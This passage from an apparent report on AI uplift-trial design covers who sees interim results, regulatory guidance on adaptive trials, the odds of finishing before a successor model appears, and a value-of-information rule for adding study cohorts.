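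The conflict is sharper when the developer pays for the trial and also decides when to release the model. A drug company has a reason to wait for results because it can't sell a new drug without them, but an AI developer can release its model at any time. The developer also has a legitimate need to know quickly if the model is dangerous. The public may be exposed to a model with weak safeguards if the committee keeps a worrying result secret, but reporting every interim analysis to the developer would let it time the release, or end the funding, to suit the results.

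A workable compromise is to limit what each group learns before the end:

| Group | What it sees during the trial |
|---|---|
| Independent statistician and monitoring committee | Results by arm |
| Investigators and laboratory staff | Enrolment, attendance and the committee's recommendation |
| Outcome assessors | Samples without the arm |
| Developer's safeguards team | An alert if uplift crosses the boundary |
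| Developer's release and funding teams | Nothing, unless an alert requires a decision from them |

Before the trial starts, the developer should commit the money and the model snapshot for the trial's full length. Another institution should appoint and pay the committee. The contract should also guarantee publication, subject to a security review by people who don't work for the developer.

The developer must not treat the absence of an alert as clearance to release, because in the worked design the first look would produce no alert 98% of the time even if the planned effect were real. When a release depends on the answer, a short study that runs to completion is a better basis for the decision than the absence of an alert partway through a longer one.

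A committee can also be slow. If its members take four weeks to meet, the wait is half as long as an eight-week cohort. They should agree on meeting dates before the trial begins and be ready to meet within a few days of receiving the results.

### Regulatory guidance

The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs for drug trials recommends keeping comparative interim results from anyone who runs the trial. ICH's draft E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, which the council endorsed on 25 June 2025, is meant to harmonise such rules. It covers trial integrity as well as statistics, according to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*.

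*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies broadly welcomed the draft guideline but objected to having to do more to justify an adaptive design than a fixed one. If regulators keep that requirement, the extra paperwork would add to the costs that Wilson and colleagues estimated.

E20 still appears to be a draft. The FDA published its version in September 2025, labelled "Not for implementation". According to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, the final guideline that the council adopted in June 2026 was on good clinical practice. The council met again in Prague in November and adopted a guideline on stability testing, according to the summary of RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, but E20's status after that meeting is unconfirmed.

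None of this guidance binds an uplift study that isn't testing a medical product. The Los Alamos paper notes that even human-subjects review may not be compulsory for research without US federal funding, though it recommends seeking review anyway. A privately funded uplift team may therefore be free to run interim analyses without a monitoring committee. The team would still be wise to follow the drug rules on access to interim data, because critics will ask who saw the data and when.

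### The race against replacement

Suppose that successors to a model arrive at random, with an average gap of m months. In this model, a release is equally likely on any day, however long ago the last one was. The chance that a trial lasting T months finishes before the next release is then

P = e^(−T/m)

If new models arrive three months apart on average, a two-month trial has a 51% chance (e^(−2/3)) of finishing before the next one arrives, and a six-month trial has a 14% chance (e^(−2)).

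The assumption that releases are random is the weak point, because developers plan releases, announce some of them and respond to competitors. If a company released a model exactly every three months, a team that started a two-month trial on release day would be sure to finish before the next release. The table compares the two extremes of random and perfectly regular releases.

| Time needed | Releases at random | Every three months, trial starts at a random time | Every three months, trial starts on release day |
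|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| 2 months | 51% | 33% | 100% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% |

Real schedules probably lie somewhere in between, so a team gains something by starting soon after a release. The chance of finishing in time also depends on what counts as a successor. METR's industry-wide count implies an average of two weeks between frontier launches. If any such launch makes the tested model obsolete, an eight-week trial has only a 2% chance of finishing before the next one.

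If a single product line releases new models at random, three months apart on average, Active Site's single batch had about a 54% chance of finishing its laboratory work before the next release. Three successive cohorts with the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries would have about a 22% chance, even if the planned effect were real and the trial could stop early.

Faster reporting would help more than either a sequential or an adaptive design. Active Site's paper appeared 237 days after the first session, and the chance that no successor to the tested model is released in that time is about 7%. Halving the laboratory work to four weeks would raise that chance to 10%. Publishing two months after the last session, instead of about six, would raise it to 27%.

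### Weighing more data against its cost

People may keep using an old model for months or years after its successor appears, but the race calculation gives results about the old model no value after that point. A better rule compares the value of more data with the cost of collecting it. Under one such rule, which Stephen Chick, Martin Forster and Paolo Pertile developed for medical trials with delayed outcomes, a trial keeps enrolling patients as long as the expected benefit of better treatment decisions exceeds the cost of the additional data. Wason and colleagues recommend related value-of-information methods for choosing between designs, but say trialists seldom use them.

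A simplified version for an uplift study is to start another cohort if

q × H × R > C

Here q is the chance that the new data will change the safeguards decision, H is the expected harm that a better decision would prevent each month, R is the expected number of months people will still use the model after the result arrives, and C is the cost of the cohort. If people stop using the model as soon as a successor appears, and releases are random, then R = m × e^(−T/m).

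Under the invented budget above, another cohort of 50 people costs $346,000. Suppose it takes two months and has a 10% chance of changing the decision. With an average of three months between releases, R is about 1.5 months, so the cohort is worth its cost only if a better decision would prevent at least $2.2 million of harm a month. If the result takes another six months to reach decision-makers, R falls to about 0.2 months and the threshold rises to nearly $17 million a month. For a model with published weights that people will use for two more years after the result, the threshold is about $144,000 a month.

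The strongest objection to using the rule directly is that nobody can estimate H precisely for a rare catastrophe. Working backwards to a break-even figure, as in this example, avoids part of the problem, because a committee can judge whether the harm plausibly exceeds that figure without agreeing on an exact number. The rule also undervalues results that remain informative about later models, as findings of clear uplift usually do. In those cases, R should include some of the later models' useful life.

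The value of q is high when the interim estimated uplift is close to the level at which the developer would tighten safeguards, and low when uplift is already clearly above or below that level. The rule can therefore stop a trial for clear uplift or for futility, and it stops more readily as the model nears retirement.

Because q depends on the data, a team that stops when q has fallen can't spend all its remaining alpha, though it could if it stopped for a model release whose timing didn't depend on the data. After a fall in q, the team has to use the boundary its spending function gives for that look, or an e-value.
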